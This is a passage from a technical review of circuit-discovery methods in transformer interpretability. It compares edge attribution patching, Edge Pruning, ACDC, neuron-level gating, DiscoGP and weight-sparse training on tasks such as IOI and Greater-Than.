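A list of important heads doesn't show which heads pass information to which. For example, a small model might have three heads in successive layers, A, B and C (not the plural detectors from the earlier example). There are six possible edges, excluding those that bring in the prompt: A → B, A → C, B → C, and one from each head to the output.

Two quite different mechanisms could use all three heads. In a chain, A picks up a signal from the prompt, B copies it from A, C copies it from B, and the output depends only on C. In a parallel mechanism, each head picks up its own signal and writes it directly to the output, which is right only if all three signals arrive. Removing any head, or any combination of heads, breaks both mechanisms, so no experiment that ablates whole heads can distinguish them. Cutting single edges can:

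| Edge cut | Chain | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | fails | works |
| B → C | fails | works |
| A → C | works | works |
| A → output | works | fails |
| B → output | works | fails |
| C → output | fails | fails |

Keeping the nodes A, B and C keeps all six edges, although each mechanism uses only three. If every head has to reach the output, directly or through other heads, 21 sets of edges fit the same list of heads. Wang and colleagues could explain the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small because they had used path patching to find out what each head sends and which later heads receive it.

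### Edge attribution patching

ACDC finds edges by cutting them one at a time, which is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of cutting every edge from one gradient. Let e be what one component adds to the input of a later one, and let L be a measure of performance such as the logit difference. Cutting the edge changes e from its normal value to its corrupted value, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in L:

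edge score = |(e_corrupted − e_normal)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e|

Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), has five steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the normal prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Use one backward pass to compute the gradient of L with respect to every component's input.
4. For each edge, subtract the upstream component's normal output from its corrupted one, and take the dot product of the result with the gradient at the downstream component's input.
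5. Average the absolute values over many pairs of prompts and keep the k edges with the highest scores.

Step 4 works because a component's input is a sum. Changing one term of the sum has the same effect as changing the whole input by that amount, so all the edges into a component share one gradient.

Conmy and colleagues adapted the head importance score to corrupted activations, and their version uses the same approximation for whole components. A head's output is part of the input to every later component, so the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at those inputs. On a single prompt, before taking absolute values, a head's score is therefore the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

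That sum can hide important edges when their scores have opposite signs. Suppose one head has two outgoing edges with scores of +0.6 and −0.5, and another has a single edge with a score of +0.2. The first head's total is only 0.1, so it ranks below the second, but ranking edges by absolute score puts both of its edges on top. Similar cancellation probably happens in the IOI circuit, where the name movers raise the right name's logit directly but also give the negative heads something to suppress.

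Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three circuits that researchers had identified by hand. EAP had the higher AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on Python documentation. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

EAP's scores were still poor estimates of the effects of cutting edges. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and overestimated those effects roughly twofold. Syed and colleagues were surprised that such a rough approximation could beat ACDC, which measures the effects. They chose the Python task for this check because its model is small, but it was also the one task where EAP lost to ACDC, so the approximation may be better on the other two.

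EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure. It takes gradients with nothing ablated, when the circuit and the full model give identical outputs. The divergence is then at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero. A variant called EAP-IG avoids this by averaging the gradients at several points between the corrupted and normal inputs.

### Giving each component its own inputs

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) replaced the gradient estimate with a learned gate for each edge. An ordinary transformer has no place for these gates, because once A adds its output to the residual stream, every later component reads a running sum that includes it. A's output therefore can't be removed from C's input while staying in B's.

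Their solution is to store the outputs of all components separately and let each component add up its own input:

input to i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

The sum runs over all earlier components j. The gate zⱼᵢ belongs to the edge from j to i, yⱼ is the output of j in the current run, and ỹⱼ is its stored output on the corrupted prompt. Opening the gates on A → B, B → C and C → output and closing the other three reproduces the chain from the example. C then receives A's corrupted output along the direct edge, but A's normal signal still reaches it through B.

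Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, which follow the Hard Concrete distribution that Voita and colleagues used for heads. They train the gates to keep the KL divergence from the full model low. They also set a target for the share of edges removed and raise it from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The penalty isn't fixed, and it grows when pruning falls behind the target. After training, they round every gate to 0 or 1.

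Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble removing enough edges with edge gates alone, so they added a gate to each component as well. An edge is kept only if its own gate and its upstream component's gate are both open. Closing a component's gate removes all of that component's outgoing edges at once, so the method prunes components as well as connections.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with separate data for finding and evaluating circuits, which earlier studies had not done. For IOI, they used 200 prompts to train the gates, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. These are the results when each method removes about 96.6% of the edges:

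| Method | KL, 200 training prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 training prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | too slow to run |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning takes about as long with 100,000 prompts as with 200 because the number of training steps is fixed. With few prompts, it uses each one many times.

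ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all remove edges, so their results differ because of how they choose which edges to remove. The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning because it trains on the same KL divergence used to evaluate the circuits, which EAP can't do. But Edge Pruning also gave the best logit differences. On IOI, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges matched an ACDC circuit with 3.2%.

The method did not clearly improve on ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Its node-level AUC was 0.826 on IOI, compared with 0.811 for ACDC, and 0.925 on Greater-Than, compared with 0.960 for ACDC. It recovered the circuits of both compiled transformers perfectly, though one needed a longer training schedule because the penalty strength was hard to tune.

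Rerunning the method with 12 random seeds gave circuits of almost the same size and faithfulness, but their edges varied more. The edges shared by two circuits usually made up about 50–70% of the edges found in at least one of them, so two circuits of equal size would share roughly two thirds to four fifths of their edges. That is far more than chance, but a single run still includes many edges that another run would leave out.

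### Edges in a model with 13 billion parameters

The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, because each component can connect to every later one. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges, while CodeLlama-13B, a model trained to write code, has 3,872,820. Testing all of CodeLlama-13B's edges with ACDC would take nearly four weeks at the speed ACDC reached on GPT-2 Small with 200 prompts. In practice it would take much longer, because each test would be much slower in a model over 100 times the size.

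Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on this model with Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". One type of prompt gave instructions and the other gave three worked examples. The circuits did almost as well as the full model:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
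| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

They conclude that the same mechanism explains a large part of the model's performance with both types of prompt. The size of that part depends on the baseline. If guessing gets half the answers right, the 653 shared edges retain about 70% of the full model's advantage over guessing when the prompt gives instructions, but only about 46% when it gives examples. This is compatible with Nam and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 uses partly different heads for the two types of prompt.

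Each of these runs used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours. Memory is a particular problem because the method selects which earlier outputs each component receives, so training has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running sum. By the last layer of GPT-2 Small, there are more than 150 of them. Bhaskar and colleagues admit that a circuit of a thousand edges is still hard to understand, and they studied only a small region of one of the CodeLlama circuits by hand.

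### Separating the unit from the estimate

Methods for finding important parts of a model differ in what they remove and in how they decide what to remove, and these two differences are easy to confuse.

| How importance is decided | Removing components | Removing edges |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | head importance score | EAP |
| Several averaged gradients | node version of EAP-IG | EAP-IG |
| Direct measurement | single-head ablation | ACDC |
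| Learned gates | Subnetwork Probing | Edge Pruning |

Many comparisons change both the unit being pruned and the method of choosing what to prune. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, left out node-pruning methods because Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC. But ACDC differs from the importance score in both respects, so we can't tell from its results whether edges are the better unit.

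The cleanest comparison keeps the gradient and changes only the unit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provide one for four language models and several tasks. They evaluate each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, using

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model has f = 1. Plotting f against circuit size gives a curve, and the area between this curve and the line f = 1 is the method's circuit-model distance, where lower is better. These are some of the distances:

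| Task and model | Nodes, one gradient | Edges, one gradient | Nodes, averaged gradients | Edges, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

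Random circuits averaged 0.72. Switching from nodes to edges improved the average far more than switching from one gradient to several.

Part of this advantage comes from how the benchmark measures size, because it counts all of a node's outgoing edges when a circuit includes that node. In the parallel mechanism with A, B and C, the best node circuit has a size of 100% and the best edge circuit 50%, even though both identify the right heads. This measure is fair in the sense that the node circuit does keep those edges, but a node method can score poorly even if it ranked the nodes well. The node methods can also keep part of a component's output, in which case the benchmark counts a proportional share of its edges, so this isn't strictly a comparison of whole heads with edges.

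Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could test the ranking directly. With one gradient, the node method had an AUC of 0.30 over edges, which is worse than random, and the edge method had 0.73. With averaged gradients, the scores were 0.62 and 0.71, so the better estimate closed most of the gap between the two methods. Overall, edges give much smaller circuits for the same behaviour, but it is less certain that they are needed to find the right parts of the model.

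Measuring effects more exactly, by cutting each edge and recording the result, didn't reliably help. This method gave an excellent distance of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen, and an AUC of only 0.28 on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow, which may explain some of the failures. The method also tests each edge with all the others in place, so it has the same problem with interactions as single-head ablation.

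Other researchers keep the same unit and improve the estimate of its importance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) keeps EAP but changes the rules of the backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a different backward rule in the benchmark's methods and reports the best distance on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

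Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train gates on either nodes or edges. Their method draws a new circuit size k at random for every training step and sets each gate to

gate = sigmoid(score + c)

with c chosen so that the gates add up to k. Raising k opens every gate a little further without changing their order, so one training run produces a single ranking for circuits of all sizes. Training older kinds of gates separately for each size cost about 50 times as much. The method did significantly better than every baseline they tested, on both nodes and edges, so improving the estimate helps with either unit. At the node level, it disagreed with the weaker gradient methods mainly about MLP blocks and hardly at all about heads.

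### What the measure rewards

In September 2026, the edge version of this method led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score, which Mueller and colleagues call the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits' logit differences, measured from the fully ablated model, averaged more than five times the full model's. The circuits strongly favour the right answer but don't reproduce the full model's behaviour.

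Arora and colleagues point out this problem themselves. They add that the score depends mostly on large circuits, since half the area comes from circuits that contain more than 50% of the model. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their standard method sometimes scored slightly below averaged gradients.

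Leaving out negative heads improves a method's score on the benchmark's performance ratio, while keeping them improves its score on the circuit-model distance, so the two measures suit different questions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how an irrelevant number in a prompt can pull a model's estimate towards it. The paper sensibly checks that its measure tracks this behaviour before using the measure to search for a circuit.

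### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

A circuit that explains how a model behaves should also give the model's wrong answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by scoring circuits separately on the prompts that the model gets right and those it gets wrong. For IOI, they compared only the logits of the two names in the prompt. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each circuit agrees with the model:

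| Circuit | Size | Model right, means | Model wrong, means | Model right, corrupted | Model wrong, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

When the replacement values are means, three of the four circuits give the right name on about 85–89% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. They perform the task better than the model they are supposed to explain. EAP-IG does best on errors, but its circuit is by far the largest.

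All three automated methods used KL divergence from the full model, which penalises a circuit for correcting one of the model's errors just as it does for making a new one. However, the model makes so few errors on IOI that they contribute little to the average. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers.

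A circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on a set of science questions, but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The rarity of wrong answers can't fully explain this gap, because the model gets 38.4% of the questions wrong.

Another possible cause is that models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers given by a similar margin. For Llama on the harder science questions, this removed the gap. A circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close correct answers. On IOI, the gap remained for every circuit in the table.

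The CodeLlama results allow a rough version of the same check. With instructions, the circuit and the full model gave the same answer on 90% of prompts. If every answer is either True or False, this figure and the two accuracies imply that the circuit reproduced about 92% of the model's correct answers and 80% of its errors. The gap is much smaller than on IOI, perhaps because the model was wrong on 18% of these prompts, so the circuit was trained to match many errors.

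Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-made IOI circuit was missing. Starting from its 26 heads, they searched for extra heads at particular token positions that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors while keeping its correct answers. On new prompts, the 63 additions they chose raised agreement with the model on its errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers raised it to only 20.4%.

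Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. Some of the added heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the prompt said that someone "gave a bone to" the other person, replacing what the added heads read at "bone" with what they would read at "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of 137 prompts. Passing only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads to the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

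So the hand-made circuit already contained the heads that produce these errors, but it lacked some of their inputs. Unlike a list of heads, an edge circuit can represent that omission. But a method that removes weak edges is likely to remove these inputs, because they change the answer on fewer than one prompt in a hundred.

### Starting with a cheaper search

Because fine-grained searches take a lot of compute, many researchers first discard most of the model with a method that takes less. For example, Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that remained after pruning with EAP, and recovered the Python circuit better than with EAP alone.

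Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined EAP with Edge Pruning in the same way. At high sparsity, EAP alone dropped some S-inhibition heads from the IOI circuit. They therefore ran EAP with a lenient threshold and used Edge Pruning's learned gates to select from the remaining edges, which kept these heads. With about 94% of edges removed, the combination took 1,579 seconds, against 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. Its KL divergence was 0.188 against 0.190, and its logit difference was slightly lower (3.42 against 3.48). They tested only IOI in GPT-2 Small and had not tuned the threshold.

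A lenient threshold keeps edges with low scores, but it can still remove important edges whose scores are misleading. In the earlier example of two heads that can replace each other, both have a gradient of exactly zero. A first pass that relies on this gradient would rank them below every edge with a tiny effect and could discard both, which would leave them out of the second search.

The first pass can also remove heads before a search for connections. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first score heads by the sizes of their weights and activations. They then compute a second score from the difference between activations on normal and corrupted prompts, to find heads that respond to the task. The second score can miss heads that the circuit needs but that behave the same way on both prompts, so the researchers keep any head retained under either score. They then run path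 patching on the remaining heads.

This reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation by 60–93%. Head pruning alone was not enough. On GPT-2 Small, each version found about 86% of the heads in the path-patching circuits but needed more heads to reach the same performance. Andersen and colleagues say this is partly because pruning ignores how heads interact.

An even finer description follows whole paths through the model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a transformer into a program in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror attention and MLP blocks. The program computes exactly the same outputs as the model if layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each block, can be replaced with a fixed linear operation.

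The program is exact but enormous, because every path gets its own variable. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. Every head makes a separate output from each existing variable, and the MLP block adds one variable, so a layer with H heads turns V variables into V(H + 1) + 1. With 12 heads per layer, there would be 27 variables after one layer, 352 after two, and about 49 trillion after 12.

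Writing out the whole program before pruning it would be impractical, so Huang and colleagues expand it in stages and prune as they go. They put gates on the connections and train them to keep both the KL divergence from the original model and the number of connections low. Then they try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple operations, such as checking whether two tokens are equal. They accept the result if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the model's at every position that counted in training.

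The method worked on many small transformers that were trained on artificial tasks and could handle inputs longer than those in training. One program found the most common token by counting how often each appeared, another copied text by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token, and a third counted brackets. These programs specify what each connection carries and what the model does with it, which a list of edges does not. For models that failed on longer inputs, the method found no short program that matched their behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms, though a program built from operations missing from the method's library would also have been hard to find.

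## Pruning neurons inside heads and MLP blocks

Edge methods usually treat each MLP block as a single node, so a circuit for GPT-2 Small can include a block without showing which of its 3,072 neurons matter. They also often keep every block. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks, and both methods kept all 12 MLP blocks each time.

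Pruning edges between neurons would give more detail, but there are too many edges. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 620 million pairs across different layers, compared with about 32,000 edges between heads and blocks. Pruning the neurons themselves takes only one score or gate per neuron.

### Scoring single neurons

The head importance score carries over directly to a gate on a single neuron, with the neuron's activation a in place of the head's output:

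neuron score = average over x of |a · ∂L/∂a|

A neuron with an activation of 3 at one position, where the derivative of the loss is −0.02, contributes 0.06 in size.

Yang, Cui and Chen (2022), in *TextPruner*, a toolkit for compressing language models, compute the score from weights instead. They collect everything that belongs to the neuron (its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights) in one vector Θ and use

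score = average over x of |Θᵀ · ∂L/∂Θ|

The outgoing weights contribute exactly a · ∂L/∂a, because scaling them has the same effect as scaling the activation. The incoming weights and bias contribute z · ∂L/∂z, where z is the neuron's input before its activation function. For a ReLU neuron, the two terms are equal, so the score is exactly twice the gate score. This doubling is an artefact of the first-order estimate, which adds the effects of deleting both sets of weights even though deleting either set alone would silence the neuron.

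This factor of two doesn't change the ranking of ReLU neurons, but it makes a neuron's score hard to compare with a head's, which uses only the head's output. Yang and colleagues prune models that use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, so the factor is roughly two, and only for strongly active neurons. Their toolkit mostly avoids this problem by setting separate targets for heads and neurons.

Neuron scores also become outdated as parts of the model are removed. When Yang and colleagues removed half the heads and half the neurons of a multilingual model in one step, accuracy was very low. They recommend pruning in at least eight rounds and recalculating the scores each time.

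Yang and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labels because it replaces the loss with the KL divergence from the original model. By their formula, every score is zero in the first round, for the same reason that EAP can't use KL divergence. The first batch of removals would be arbitrary, and the scores could guide removals only in later rounds. Even so, Yang and colleagues report results about as good as with labels, and sometimes better.

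### Gates on blocks, heads and neurons at once

Haider and colleagues instead learn a gate for each attention block, each MLP block and each head. They also learn a gate for each of the 64 numbers that a head passes to its output matrix, each MLP neuron, and each of the 768 numbers in an MLP block's output. They call these three kinds of smaller unit neurons, though only the MLP neurons are neurons in the usual sense. GPT-2 Small has about 55,000 gates in total.

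The model's weights stay frozen, and the gates follow the Hard Concrete distribution. Each training step runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one side by side. As in Edge Pruning, each gate mixes the two activations, so an open gate passes on the normal one and a closed gate the corrupted one. Training minimises

loss = (1 − λ) · (KL divergence + margin loss) + λ · (expected share of open gates)

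The margin loss is zero once the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a set amount, and grows as the gap falls below that amount. Haider and colleagues rescale the penalty on open gates so that tens of thousands of neurons don't outweigh 144 heads. After training, they keep each gate that is more likely than not to be above zero. Closing a block's gate removes everything inside the block.

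These are their results for IOI:

| | Edge Pruning | Gates at every level |
|---|---|---|
| Heads pruned (%) | 43.05 | 76.4 |
| MLP blocks pruned (%) | 0 | 50 |
| MLP neurons pruned (%) | 0 | 73.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| KL divergence | 0.169 | 0.466 |
| Logit difference | 3.62 | 5.01 |

The two circuits pick the right name about equally often, but the smaller one's predictions are much further from the full model's. The margin loss is a likely cause, because it rewards a circuit for favouring the right name whether or not the full model does. Edge Pruning trains only on KL divergence. The smaller circuit also drops all attention in layer 11, including head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. GPT-2 Small's logit difference was 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts, so a value of 5.01 suggests a circuit that favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

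The Greater-Than task gives better evidence for the method. Pruning left only nine heads and 9% of the MLP neurons, yet KL divergence was 0.048, close to Edge Pruning's 0.044, and accuracy was higher (0.992 compared with 0.970). On a third task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, accuracy was again similar to Edge Pruning's, but KL divergence was much higher (0.337 compared with 0.070).

Pruning on IOI removed 73.6% of the neurons, and 50 of those percentage points came from removing six whole MLP blocks. In the six remaining blocks, 53% of the neurons survived, so nearly half were unnecessary for this test. A block-level circuit could not have revealed this. But each remaining block still had at least 1,454 neurons, far too many to read one by one.

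The method also takes less time and memory than Edge Pruning because it doesn't have to store every component's output separately. On GPT-2 Small, it took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning. Haider and colleagues could therefore run it on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU, and it pruned 91% of that model's heads for IOI.

On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, five random seeds gave very similar circuits. Nam and colleagues, by contrast, found unstable gates in Llama models. The results differ perhaps because IOI prompts are so similar to one another.

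Haider and colleagues sort the 58 surviving heads in this model into roles like those in GPT-2 Small, but one label looks wrong. They call a head an S-inhibitor, meaning that it suppresses the repeated name, if it attends to that name and lowers the difference between the correct name's logit and the repeated name's (correct minus repeated). Suppressing the repeated name would raise that difference.

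### Counting heads and counting edges

Judging an edge-pruning method by its node count makes it look worse than it is. Suppose one circuit keeps 80 heads with a single edge each, and another keeps 20 heads in different layers with all 190 possible edges between them. An edge penalty favours the first circuit because it has fewer than half as many edges, while a node penalty favours the second because it has a quarter as many heads.

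Haider and colleagues count a head as pruned by an edge method only if it has no connections left to the rest of the circuit, so a head with one weak surviving edge counts as fully kept. The comparison is even less informative for neurons, because Edge Pruning has no gates on them and so scores zero unless it disconnects a whole block.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has the opposite bias because it favours edge methods by counting edges. Haider and colleagues also report edge counts, assuming that all surviving nodes stay connected. By this count, Edge Pruning removes slightly more edges than their method on IOI (94.77% against 93.73%), many more on the pronoun task (98.88% against 94.69%), and slightly fewer on Greater-Than (98.75% against 99.21%). The assumption overstates the size of their circuits. When they also pruned edges between the surviving nodes, the share of edges left on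 IOI fell from 6.6% to 2.9%, while accuracy fell from 0.984 to 0.961.

Haider and colleagues argue for smaller nodes mainly because edges between whole heads and blocks miss structure inside them. That is true, and the removal of neurons from surviving MLP blocks supports it. But a list of neurons, like a list of heads, doesn't show which of them exchange information, so the chain and the parallel mechanism would look identical if A, B and C were neurons. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their gates.

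Half the MLP blocks can be pruned on IOI, but closed gates still pass on corrupted activations. The result therefore shows only that the task doesn't require those blocks to distinguish the original prompt from the corrupted one. GPT-2 Small might still need them to do the task.

### Pruning weights and edges together

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) present DiscoGP, a method that learns a gate for every weight inside the heads and MLP blocks and for every edge between them. A closed gate sets its weight or edge to zero rather than substituting a corrupted activation. The forward pass rounds each gate to 0 or 1, while the backward pass ignores the rounding so that gradients can pass through.

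The training loss has three terms. The first penalizes differences between the circuit's answer and the full model's, the second penalizes open gates, and the third penalizes the rest of the model for favoring one answer over another when it runs alone. The third term steers the search toward components that are necessary as well as sufficient.

On IOI, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges. This circuit was 100% accurate, while the rest of the model scored 49.2%, about chance. An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6% when Yu and colleagues set everything outside it to zero.

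They conclude that earlier IOI circuits are not faithful and that corrupted activations make the test too easy. As evidence, they compare the activations each edge carries on normal and corrupted prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 on IOI, compared with 0.597 when the replacement activations came from an unrelated sentence.

However, IOI prompts and their corrupted versions are nearly the same sentence, so their activations should be similar. The information about which name is right may be a small part of each activation vector, and a small change can remove it. ACDC also chose its edges using corrupted activations, so replacing activations with zeros can break its circuit, much as zeroing the constant head C breaks the invented model. The 51.6% mostly confirms Miller and colleagues' point that faithfulness depends on the ablation method.

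Haider and colleagues raise the opposite worry about zeros. Gates trained this way may build a new solution out of the model's parts instead of finding the one the model uses, much as a search can find working subnetworks inside a network with random weights. This risk should be greatest when every weight has a gate, because there are so many possible combinations. A good test would be to run DiscoGP on a scrambled copy of GPT-2 Small, as Conmy and colleagues did with their methods on a smaller model.

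Yu and colleagues also report a much lower KL divergence for DiscoGP on IOI (0.02) than Haider and colleagues find in their rerun (6.69). Yu and colleagues compute it over only the possible answers, while Haider and colleagues compute it over the whole vocabulary. Both results are consistent with a circuit that chooses well between two names but otherwise predicts text very differently from GPT-2 Small.

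Pruning individual weights rarely removes whole neurons. Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 incoming weights. If pruning kept a random 1.79% of all weights, the chance of a given neuron losing all its incoming weights would be 0.9821⁷⁶⁸, or about one in a million. In Haider and colleagues' rerun on IOI, DiscoGP's circuit contained only a small fraction of the weights but every MLP neuron.

Yu and colleagues also compared circuits for two grammar tasks, in which the model must choose a pronoun such as "themselves" that matches the subject in number or in gender. The circuits shared 18.3% of their edges but only 0.9% of their weights. They suggest that edges guide the function while weights store information specific to each task. It is also possible that many different sets of weights work equally well and each search finds a different one. Repeating the search on the same task with different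 seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

### When one neuron carries two features

A perfect neuron-level search could still return the wrong units. Suppose a model tracks two features of its text: p is 1 if the subject is plural, and q is 1 if the text is inside quotation marks. It stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = p + q  n₂ = p − q

Later layers can recover both features exactly, since p = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and q = (n₁ − n₂)/2, but neither neuron represents a single feature. Setting n₂ to zero changes the value that later layers read for p to (p + q)/2. A singular subject inside quotation marks then gives 0.5, the same as a plural subject outside them. Removing n₂ therefore damages both features, but keeping both neurons leaves the quotation-mark feature in a circuit meant to explain plurals.

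The problem may not show up on the task's own prompts. If none of them contain quotation marks, q is always 0 and both neurons look like pure plural detectors. The circuit would pass tests of sufficiency and necessity, but its description would still be wrong on other text.

A model with two features and two neurons could give each feature its own neuron. Under the superposition hypothesis, however, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so some features must share neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as an ordinary model approximating a much larger network in which the features would be separate.

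Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can already be small. But even if a task needs only a few neurons, each of them could also be used for other tasks.

### Training models with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to solve the problem during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard to spread a feature across many neurons, which encourages the model to represent each feature with its own neuron.

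They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node is one neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one number that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes.

The search trains a gate on each node to keep both the task loss and the number of open gates low. Every gate is fully open or fully closed throughout training, and a closed gate replaces the node's activation with its mean over the general training data. This is a stricter test than using the mean over the task's own prompts, which would preserve information those prompts share. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

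Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted general text equally well. Part of this difference is expected, because size was measured mainly by the number of edges, and training had already removed most of the possible edges from the sparse models. Comparing the number of nodes as well would help show how much better the sparse models separate their tasks.

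At every target loss, the learned gates found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient score did. The gates had some advantages. Gao and colleagues ran 256 trials to tune the search for each combination of model and task. They also adjusted the scale and offset of the pruned model's final logits, and say it is unclear whether that is justified. Still, the result agrees with the earlier comparisons on attention heads, where learned selections also beat gradient rankings when few heads remained. Gao and colleagues also tried Hard Concrete gates, which did no better than their own gates.

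The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Near the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. This determines which mark the model predicts.

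This is far more specific than an edge between an MLP block and a head, since it shows what each connection carries.

Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by ablation. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged it. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the sparse model close one bracket too many. Predictions like these are better evidence than a faithfulness score, because they concern inputs that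 the search never used.

In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so replacing an activation with its value on the other prompt leaves the name intact. A search with corrupted activations would therefore ignore the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs it. Gao and colleagues found that such searches gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. Haider and colleagues' gates have the same limitation.

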